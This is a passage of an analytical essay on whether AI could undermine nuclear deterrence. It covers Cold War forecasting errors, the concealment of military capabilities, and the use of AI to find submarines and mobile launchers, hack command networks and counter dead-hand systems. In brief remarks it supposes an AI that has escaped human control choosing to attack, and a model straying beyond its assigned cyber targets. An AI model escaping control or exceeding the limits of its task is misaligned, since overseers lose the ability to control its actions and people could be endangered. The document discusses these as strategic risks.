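An attack on the silos would also not have disarmed the United States, because about half of its strategic warheads were on submarines. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, noted that Soviet submarines could hit bomber bases within minutes, while ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both attacks at once, the United States would have time to launch its silo-based missiles after the bomber bases were hit. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine attack so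 that both landed together, the bombers would have time to take off.

President Carter had planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an attacker could not tell which ones were full. Scowcroft's commission recommended putting 100 of them in existing silos, which were supposedly vulnerable to a Soviet first strike, and the United States deployed 50. The fear had persisted for political reasons. Pipes and other members of Team B belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and Ronald Reagan made the "window of vulnerability" an issue in the 1980 election. The American build-up frightened Soviet leaders, especially in 1983.

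### When the fear was justified

People remember these four cases as scares because the forecasts failed, so a list of scares will contain mostly errors. The cases are therefore weak evidence that any fear of a knock-out blow is inflated. Some American worries of the same period were well founded.

In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues at RAND studied where the United States should base its bombers. The Air Force planned to fly its medium-range bombers to airfields overseas as war approached and attack from there. In their main report of 1954, Wohlstetter's team calculated that about 120 Soviet atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy at least three-quarters of the bombers on those airfields. They compared the cost of several arrangements, counting only the bombers that would survive to attack, and recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the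 overseas bases just for refuelling. The Air Force adopted much of this. By the early 1960s it kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes.

Wohlstetter's problem was easier than that of the bomber and missile forecasters, who had to estimate the number of weapons that the Soviet Union had hidden or not yet built. He needed some assumptions about Soviet bombs and aircraft, but most of his answer depended on the location of American bases, the spacing of parked aircraft and the warning time, all of which the Air Force could measure. A government has more reason to trust a warning about weaknesses in its own forces than one about another country's hidden strengths.

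American officials worried too little about how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists had guessed that it would take them about five years from 1945, which was close, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had talked of up to 20 years. None of them knew how much Soviet spies had learned from inside that project.

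A fear can also look false afterwards because it led people to prevent the harm. If the Air Force had moved its bombers and nobody had ever attacked the old bases, a later critic could have called Wohlstetter an alarmist. Titmuss raises this problem for Britain. Shelters, evacuation and Germany's failure to attack when war broke out may explain part of the difference between the 50 to 72 casualties expected per ton of bombs and the 15 to 20 that occurred. Casualty rates fell steeply even a few miles from the centre of London, so moving people a short distance saved lives. British fighters also helped push the Germans into bombing at night, when a ton of bombs caused about a third fewer casualties than by day.

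But the remedies cannot fully explain why the forecasts were wrong. Even raising the observed rate by half, to match daytime raids, gives only 22 to 30 casualties per ton. Titmuss thinks the difference between forecast and outcome is too wide to explain on technical or statistical grounds alone, and he also blames exaggerated ideas about bombing and German air power. Remedies explain even less of the error in the missile gap. The Soviet Union had never deployed more than a handful of the missiles, so the programmes that the United States began after Sputnik cannot be the reason there were so few.

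### Weapons that work only while secret

States do not always display their best weapons, which makes forecasting harder. *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, from the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, defines clandestine capabilities as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A method of tracking submarines is one example, because a navy that learned how the method worked could change its submarines or their routes to avoid detection.

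A secret capability can help to win a war, but it cannot prevent one, because a rival cannot fear a weapon it does not know about. Long (2016) compares this to the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which would automatically destroy the world if anyone attacked the Soviet Union, but which the Soviet government has not yet announced. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) also discusses the film. But if the owner reveals the capability, the rival may find a counter to it.

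Most scholars had concluded that states therefore keep quiet. Brendan Green and Austin Long qualify this in *Conceal or Reveal*, where they argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and when they doubt that the rival could respond with countermeasures. A simple inequality shows why. Let G be the political gain from revealing the capability and V its wartime value while secret. Let c be the chance that the rival counters it once it knows, and r the share of the loss that the owner could replace by other means. Revealing pays if

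G > c × (1 − r) × V.

If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of finding a counter and the owner has no replacement, the political gain must exceed 80 per cent of the wartime value. If the chance is 25 per cent and the owner can replace half the loss, the gain need only exceed 12.5 per cent.

States can also reveal part of a secret. In the 1980s the US Navy openly discussed hunting Soviet missile submarines in wartime while hiding how it would find them. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three reasons states reveal secret capabilities during crises: to substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate another drawback of revealing a capability, which is that the technology may spread to others.

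A rival that knows this has to guess how strong the other side is. Silence does not prove weakness, because a state with a real secret weapon would often be silent too. Displays of strength are also unreliable. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and he could do so only because the Soviet Union was closed to outsiders.

A search that finds no weapons should reassure a government only to the extent that it would have found them if they existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden missile force. If a search that would find such a force 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability drops to 17 per cent. If the search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability drops only to 47 per cent. So LeMay's argument about unphotographed territory was reasonable when a few U-2 flights had covered a small part of the Soviet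 Union. It became much weaker in 1961, once satellites had photographed many of the likely sites. Team B made a different mistake when it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet system as a hint that the system existed.

AI may change these calculations for cyber weapons. Attackers have always had a strong reason to keep flaws in a rival's software secret, because the rival can fix any flaw they reveal. But if an AI system could find new flaws faster than the rival repaired them, r in the inequality would be high, and the system's owner could reveal some flaws and still have others to exploit. By this logic, the states with the best AI might be the most willing to show some of what it can do.

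### What outsiders can see of AI

Two essays in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discuss how well states can observe one another's progress in AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, stresses that states can count a rival's nuclear missiles and bases but have little to count in AI, where progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful that states can observe computing power, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments and companies can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have.

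Brundage also lists what such estimates miss. A country may use data centres in another country, outsiders have difficulty verifying what a cluster is doing, and better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect, get more out of the same chips. A data centre is therefore more like an aircraft factory than a parked bomber. Knowing its size helps narrow estimates of what it may produce, but the bomber gap shows that those estimates can still vary widely.

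The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 was a small example of the problem. On 20 January the Chinese company released R1, a model anyone could download, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment".

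Much of the alarm came from a report that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier model on which R1 was built, and left out prior research and experiments. DeepSeek had explained this in a document published a month earlier, in December. Investors had first underestimated a Chinese laboratory and then, for a few days, exaggerated how cheaply it worked. In Washington, some politicians and analysts thought American limits on chip exports to China had failed, while others wanted to tighten them.

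DeepSeek had published its model, and anyone could test it within hours. A government trying to judge a secret military system would have no such check, so its search would be closer to the 10 per cent kind in the earlier example than to the 80 per cent kind.

### Ambiguity or speed

Because of this uncertainty, Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous. States know that powerful systems may be coming but cannot tell how close a rival is, so they will tend to assume the worst and may decide to act before they fall behind. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten this period, and that AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis. By openness she means publishing enough test results and information about computing power for other governments to follow progress. Companies could still keep their designs and training data secret.

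Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the leading ones have written policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. System cards, the reports companies publish with their models, now typically describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks, whereas companies used to hold some models back for months. He also thinks speed makes war more likely. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways to communicate with each other. With AI, the strategic situation might change within weeks. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to attack on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, although it would usually be called preventive.

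Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and hurrying would gain little. Kreps's case for speed is strongest if progress would otherwise be slow.

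The missile gap supports half of her argument, because uncertainty drove the scare and better information ended it. But aircraft and satellites showed the Americans how few missiles the Soviet Union had, without the Soviet Union having to build them faster. Rapid progress could even increase uncertainty, because a careful estimate of a rival's AI might be out of date by the time it reached a minister.

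Better information can also make a rivalry more dangerous. Kreps attributes the crises between 1945 and 1962, including Cuba, to deep uncertainty. But by the autumn of 1961 American officials knew that Khrushchev was bluffing, and in October they said publicly that the United States had the stronger force. Many historians think this exposure was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. A state that falls behind in AI may likewise prefer its rivals to remain uncertain, and may act recklessly once they learn that it is behind.

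Kreps concedes that openness poses a prisoner's dilemma because a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that does not. She suggests small, verifiable steps, including tracking computing power and measuring energy use. Brundage wants similar monitoring, but to enforce common safety standards. For either purpose, inspectors would have to distinguish a cluster training a commercial assistant from one analysing sonar data to find submarines, even though the two could use the same chips.

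## Whether AI could find and destroy a nuclear arsenal

CSIS, a Washington research centre, points out that the United States, Russia and China all protect their nuclear forces partly by hiding a large share of them. An attacker has to find these weapons before it can destroy them. Finding them mostly means picking faint signals out of a great deal of data, which AI has become much better at.

Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. His central claim is that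 such a strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. They can listen for a submarine's machinery, or send out a pulse of sound and wait for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the hunter's position. Modern missile submarines are very quiet and move slowly, and layers of water at different temperatures bend sound away from the listener.

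In the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines, according to Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Many of those submarines were noisy, however. The Soviet navy built quieter ones and kept many of them in defended seas near home.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image from radar echoes that a satellite collects along its path. SAR works at night and through cloud. Research has shown that in certain conditions it can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, though it cannot detect the submarine itself underwater. Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly and stay deep, which makes their wakes fainter. Pimpale would therefore add satellites with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of laser light and could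 detect even a stationary submarine in clear weather.

He says that some kinds of lidar can detect submarines down to 200 metres, but this depends heavily on the water. In the clearest parts of the ocean, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength per metre, so about 0.03 per cent remains after travelling 200 metres down and 200 back. Where the loss is 5 per cent per metre, only about a billionth remains. These figures leave out the light that the hull absorbs, so 200 metres is probably a best case.

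AI would help most by combining results from different sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Suppose a navy is looking for ten submarines and divides the ocean into 3.6 million squares, each ten kilometres on a side. Its sensor detects a submarine 99 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares. One sweep would produce about ten real detections and 3,600 false alarms. If the navy added a second sensor of the same quality and counted only squares where both raised the alarm, the false alarms would drop to about four.

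Requiring each submarine to show up on both sensors lowers the chance of detecting all ten from 90 per cent to 82. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently, but a whale or a good decoy might fool both.

Satellites would give only occasional glimpses of a submarine. One moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen, and within about 180,000 after a day. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently, and that drones cannot yet operate well enough on their own. AI may well make them autonomous enough, but it would help less with battery life or with sending reports from under water, where radio hardly works. A drone that can cruise slowly for weeks may also be unable to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine that speeds away.

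The United States is funding research on such drones and plans to launch the first satellite of a SAR constellation in 2028. Nobody has publicly shown that satellites or drones can follow a quiet missile submarine across the open ocean, although a navy that could do it would have good reason to keep it secret.

The attacker would then have to sink every submarine at nearly the same moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on a discussion forum, points out that an attacker unsure of a submarine's exact position would have to use warheads to cover large areas of sea. China, with only about 600 warheads, could do this less easily than the United States.

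### Mobile launchers

Russia and China keep most of their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime, where they are as easy to find as silos. Pimpale therefore thinks an attack without warning is the most feasible kind, since the attacker would need to search only for the few submarines at sea. Tracking the trucks matters once the victim has raised its alert level and sent them out.

How well an attacker can track a truck depends on how often a sensor observes the same place, called the revisit rate. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If a satellite passes every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. Heavy trucks mostly have to use roads, which narrows the search further. But the truck can also move while the attacker's missile is in flight, so the attacker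 would need to either update the missile's aim on the way or destroy a wide area.

A large enough constellation of satellites could nearly eliminate the gaps between passes, and computers could search the images far faster than people can. Pimpale expects that an attacker could then find most of the dispersed launchers, but he concedes that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

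The US and Israeli war against Iran in spring 2026 was a partial test. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence and rank targets, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). On 12 March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's missile launchers. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that this figure had hardly changed after a week of intensive bombing.

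After five weeks of strikes, American intelligence thought about half of Iran's missile launchers survived, possibly including some buried under rubble, according to Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. Iran had also put out many decoys, and Ynetnews reported that US officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real.

At the end of the campaign, Israel claimed to have destroyed or disabled about 330 of 470 launchers. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* reports that about 100 of these were only trapped in tunnels whose entrances Israel had bombed. So even by Israel's count, about 140 launchers, or 30 per cent, remained usable, and the share would rise to about half if Iran dug out the trapped ones.

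An analyst in The New Arab's *Battered, not broken* compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. A survey for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers. The attackers in 2026 did far better, but not nearly well enough for a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

A nuclear attacker's warheads would not have to land as close to a truck to destroy it as the weapons used in Iran did, and blocking a tunnel for a few hours might be enough if more warheads were on their way. But the United States and Israel had destroyed most of Iran's air defences and could keep searching for weeks. Russia's and China's air defences are much stronger, and any launcher that survived the first half hour could fire.

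Bracken wrote in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding such missiles. He warned that this would feed an arms race, because a state can offset better tracking by building more missiles.

### Silos

AI would help an attacker least against silos, because the attacker already knows where they are. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, though only under generous assumptions. In those years, American politicians were publicly worrying about their own silos.

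Like Lieber and Press, Pimpale expects better accuracy to allow smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people, by his estimate tens of thousands rather than millions. Today's larger warheads can already destroy silos, so this would do little to raise the attack's chance of success.

The attacker's bigger problem is that the silos may be empty when its warheads arrive. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which gives the attacker a margin of about five minutes, and less against silos deeper inland. But the attacker would first have to move several submarines close to the victim's coast without causing alarm, and the victim might have new sensors of its own in those waters. The attack would also fail if the victim had already decided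 how to respond to a warning and needed only five minutes to confirm it.

### Whether falling costs could make it affordable

Pimpale's longer essay is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI can by then do most programming and almost all low-expertise office work. It does not assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. This forecast looks cautious for programming. Pimpale says the systems of 2026 can do tasks that take a person an hour, with 80 per cent reliability. If the length of these tasks doubled every seven months, AI would manage tasks of 24 working hours in under three years. The forecast is less secure for hardware, because current systems are poor at physical reasoning. He acknowledges this and expects companies to fix it by paying for better training data.

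Pimpale also has to show that brainwork makes up most of the cost of military hardware, and he uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to do so. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for building and launching rockets, which involves some office work but also welding, assembly and materials.

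If AI did all the research and administration for free, these companies would still have about a third to a half of their present costs. The tenfold reduction Pimpale predicts would also require building and launching to become three to five times cheaper.

He argues that parts would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, because makers have few sales over which to spread those costs. But a bulk order for thousands of satellites would lower the price even without AI. The remaining cost would be mostly materials and factory work, where better design software saves less. A large fall in costs is plausible, but these figures do not show that AI would cause a tenfold one.

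Cheap satellites would also have to work as intended. Pimpale is probably right that money and numbers have been the main obstacles for mobile launchers and silos. His claim that physics is not the obstacle is weakest for submarines, the weapons that matter most, because a thousand lidar satellites cannot detect anything through murky water any better than one can.

His last premise is that the attacker finishes before the victim can respond. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years once it had a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and accepts that a small lead makes the scheme harder. If China's costs fell seven months after America's, it would soon be building countermeasures cheaply. He also notes that AI stops speeding up research once people cannot run experiments fast enough. For example, a ten-year programme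 that includes four years of building and testing would still take four years if design were instant.

### Deception and the limits of computing

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that better computers will not reveal everything on a battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons. The first is that data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or the enemy has planted false data. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and the data cannot fully supply one. The second is computational complexity. As sensors add data, the work of fitting it all together can grow too fast for any computer to keep up.

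Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks, then photographs them again an hour later. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the two pictures, but a computer can find the best match quickly because mathematicians know an efficient method. With three or more pictures, if the score for a match depends on each truck's whole route, nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

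A computer may still do well in practice. Lin points out that the complexity result describes the worst case, and most battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than the best one. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI because the theory's results mainly concern fully general methods on problems that grow without limit. An arsenal has a few hundred launchers at most. If satellites watched each truck continuously from the moment it left its garrison, there would be no separate pictures to match.

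A problem that is intractable in theory can still have good approximate solutions, but they are hard to trust here because a defender can arrange its trucks, tunnels and decoys to make tracking as confusing as possible. Weather forecasters, who also rely on approximations, face no such opponent. A disarming strike also needs a better approximation than most military operations do, since even a few missed launchers could destroy cities.

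Geist's point about bad data is harder to answer. If a decoy and a real launcher look the same to every sensor, more computing power will not help the attacker tell them apart. With 100 launchers and 300 such decoys in the field, each object the attacker finds has a 25 per cent chance of being real, and the attacker would have to destroy all 400 to be sure of destroying every launcher.

AI could produce this kind of confusion as well as sort through it. In 2019 Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal wrote in War on the Rocks that technologies of misdirection seemed to be winning (Geist and Blumenthal, *Military Deception*). Their article describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would plan deception automatically. Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* includes faked radio signals and physical objects that fool image-recognition software, according to a review in Insight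 Turkey. He argues that the techniques that might find a hidden submarine are also the best tools for defeating the search.

Earlier predictions about sensors have repeatedly failed, which supports Geist's view. Lin repeats Geist's quotation from General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, who said in 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That quarter-century ended shortly before the war with Iran. Still, these failures do not prove that the next prediction will fail.

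*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and advises the US military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. Geist co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his view.

### An operation nobody can test

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, broadly agrees with Geist. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he first complains about a way of arguing over AGI that he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone suggests that AGI could hack a rival's nuclear command network. When a critic replies that the rival can disconnect that network from others, the first person suggests that AGI could brainwash the operators. Fearon says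 that if AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss.

He proposes some limits instead. AGI cannot break the laws of physics, and it cannot predict a coin toss in a private room because it lacks the information it would need. So if a commander tosses a coin to pick a launcher's next hiding place, AGI cannot predict the choice until the order goes out or the truck moves. AGI also cannot change how thousands of people in factories and armed forces work just by having a good idea.

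This is a sound objection to anyone who invokes superintelligence without explaining what it would do, but it does not refute Pimpale, whose attacker uses known kinds of satellites and missiles. Fearon also credits the defender with a good deal of ingenuity. For instance, he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make nuclear communications impenetrable. There may be such a way, but his expectation is not evidence for it.

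Fearon's stronger argument starts, like Winter-Levy's, from the fact that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. He adds that the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, so nobody could reliably estimate its odds. If 1,000 steps all had to succeed, each would need to be about 99.99 per cent reliable for the operation to have a 90 per cent chance of success. It would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that one step was that reliable. Planners could use spares so that some failures would not matter, but they would still have to guess how the enemy would behave.

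Parts of the operation can be tested, though, and Fearon gives this too little weight. A navy can test its sensors on its own submarines. It can also follow a rival's submarines for years and check its tracking when the boats return to port. If it had located every boat every day for five years, its leaders would have real evidence that they could find the fleet. They would still not know whether the rival was saving some countermeasures for wartime, or whether their own weapons would all arrive on time.

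A leader might attack without being certain of success if the alternatives looked worse. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, because few political aims would justify the risk, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In the comments below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author says that a government that cares about its citizens would need a huge technical lead before it attacked, while an authoritarian government, or an AI that had escaped human control, might accept heavier losses and so attack with a smaller lead.

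### What the defender could do in time

A worried government can take some countermeasures within days. It can send trucks out of their garrisons and more submarines to sea, if it has the crews, and vary their routes at random. These measures would defeat the peacetime attack that Pimpale considers most feasible. A state that fears an attack without warning cannot wait for a crisis to begin them, but they are tiring and expensive to keep up for years, and weapons on the road are more exposed to accidents and theft.

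Decoys and tunnels take longer but still cost much less than a new fleet. Decoys have to fool more than a camera, because an inflatable truck that looks right in a photograph may look wrong on radar, and a real launcher travels with guards and support vehicles. AI that compares many kinds of data would force the defender to build more elaborate decoys. Lin explains that the defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks against simulated attacks. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could respond to each trick faster. But the attacker would first have to notice the trick, and it would have no reason to re-examine a decoy it believed was real.

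Submarines could also shelter in protected waters. Fearon cites a colleague, Andrew Lim, who suggested that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines and drones would have great trouble getting in. But Lake Superior has less than one four-thousandth of the ocean's area, so satellites would have far less water to search, and Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, which would barely cover a large missile submarine. Defended coastal seas present the same tradeoff to a lesser degree, since enemy forces would have trouble entering them but would know roughly where to search.

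New submarines would probably come too late. Three researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031 (Generous, Cook and Pruet 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*). Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is right, a government that ordered new submarines when it saw the threat would not have them by the time the attacker was ready. Generous and colleagues therefore want the United States to prepare many different ways to retaliate in advance, though they admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

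The danger varies greatly between countries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even a large American lead in AI would probably not be enough against China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time its present arsenal gives it to build a better one. Russia has many more warheads but little AI of its own, and according to the essay it would fall behind more through economic decline than through a single attack. The smaller nuclear states are the most exposed to a disarming strike. Fearon cites North Korea to show that nuclear weapons can protect a poor country from much stronger enemies, provided it deploys them so that enough would survive. North Korea has few weapons and no proven fleet of missile submarines, so it depends heavily on trucks, tunnels and decoys to protect its arsenal.

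## Whether AI could block retaliation: command networks and missile defence

An attacker that cannot find every enemy weapon might still prevent retaliation if its strike misses only a few launchers. It could keep the order to fire from reaching them or shoot down their missiles in flight, and AI might help with both.

### Cutting off the order to fire

Nuclear weapons themselves are poor targets for hackers. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons have no network connections and can run on 1950s technology. They think an AI would have a better chance against the systems that transmit launch orders.

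In the United States, those systems belong to a nuclear command network that has more than 150 parts, according to Nikita Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It includes satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, detectors of nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command posts, and the radio links between them. An attacker could try to blind the sensors, isolate the leaders or stop the launch order from reaching the crews. Any of these attacks would have to work against every surviving weapon. It would also have to be well timed, because the victim would raise the alarm and disperse its forces if the attack came too early, and would already have launched its silo-based missiles if it came too late.

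Having several routes for the order to retaliate helps the victim. If there are six independent routes and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, it has only a 53 per cent chance of blocking all six. But the routes may not be independent, and an AI that found a flaw in software shared by several could block them together. Winter-Levy says states guard against this by using different frequencies and different software, and sometimes by avoiding digital technology altogether. The US Air Force stored some of its nuclear messaging software on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

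The effect would also be temporary, because technicians can restart computers, replace parts and switch to backups. In October 2010 a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming cut launch crews off from 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the force, for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by sending the command from an aircraft.

An hour's delay in ordering retaliation would matter a great deal for missiles in silos. In Pimpale's scenario of a low-flying missile fired from a submarine, delaying the order by 20 minutes would raise the attacker's margin from about five minutes to 25. But a submarine at sea can retaliate days later, once someone has restored contact. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyber attack would mostly give the attacker more time for the rest of the strike. The attacker would still have to find the submarines and the trucks.

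Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright. He thinks AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse the system, delay its warnings or make leaders trust them less, and he cites the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found. A leader with 15 minutes to decide might well hesitate over a warning that looked unreliable. But a government whose sensors failed during a crisis might take the failure as the first sign of an attack.

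AI could also help with physical attacks on command posts by tracking those that move on trucks or aircraft. It would help less against the deepest bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground, because even an attacker who knows exactly where they are may be unable to destroy them with a direct nuclear hit.

### Air gaps, delegation and the Dead Hand

Fearon proposes protecting the command network from hacking by disconnecting it from all others, which engineers call an air gap. This closes the easiest way in but is not a complete defence. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, got into an isolated plant, probably on a USB drive carried inside. Attackers could also get in through the new parts and software that isolated computers still need, or through the sensor data that early-warning computers have to accept. An attacker can jam the radio link to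 a submarine without entering any computer, although forging an order would require the right codes.

Governments have therefore also planned for the case in which no order arrives. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him, which is known as pre-delegation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. Cutting off communications from London would not stop him from opening it, and a long silence might help convince him that the country had been destroyed.

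The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. Soviet officers who worked on it say that it had a human crew, though it is often described as fully automatic. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. It would then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check for contact with the General Staff. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the missiles below. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

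Perimeter makes an attack on communications much less useful, because loss of contact is one of the conditions for launching. An attacker would also have to disable its sensors, bunker and rockets. Valery Yarynich, one of the officers who worked on it, argued that it also reduced the risk of a mistaken launch, because Soviet leaders could wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But they kept the system secret until after the Cold War, so it could not have discouraged an American attack.

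Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make such arrangements more attractive. As far as the public knows, the American president has sole authority to launch, and they suggest that AI-guided assassination drones could make this too risky. The United States might then give launch authority to more people. More states might also build dead-hand systems, perhaps ones that fire unless somebody regularly sends a coded signal. Such a system would launch if an attacker blocked the signal, but also if the transmitter broke. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. States might adopt them just because they feared AI hacking, whether or not it would have worked.

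### What cyber tests can measure

Mythos showed that AI can find software flaws, and companies and governments test how capable models are at such tasks. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved its "Critical" level of cyber capability for models that could, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One skill worth testing is carrying out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers' software or equipment. These attacks are one of the few ways into an isolated network, so a model that was good at them could threaten nuclear command.

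Even if an AI model scored highly in simulated cyberattacks, a general could not tell from the score how likely a real attack on a nuclear command network would be to succeed. Testers can simulate only systems they know, and governments keep the designs of their nuclear networks secret. An attacker would also need several break-ins to work at once on the first attempt, whereas a criminal hacker who fails can try again. The attacker would then have to keep the victim's technicians from restoring contact, which takes different skills from breaking in. A model that strayed beyond its assigned targets could also ruin the operation by setting off an alarm before the missiles were ready.

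Winter-Levy adds that an attacker would probably have to enter the network long before the strike and stay hidden. If the victim had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the intrusion, or of accidentally removing it during an update, the attacker would have only a 54 per cent chance of still having access after a year. Discovery could also start a crisis.

The victim can also use AI to look for flaws, and it can search its own code directly, while the attacker has to guess at parts of it. This advantage depends on how quickly the victim fixes the flaws it finds. Armed forces change nuclear software slowly because they have to test each change, so a flaw might remain unfixed for months after an AI discovered it.

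### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

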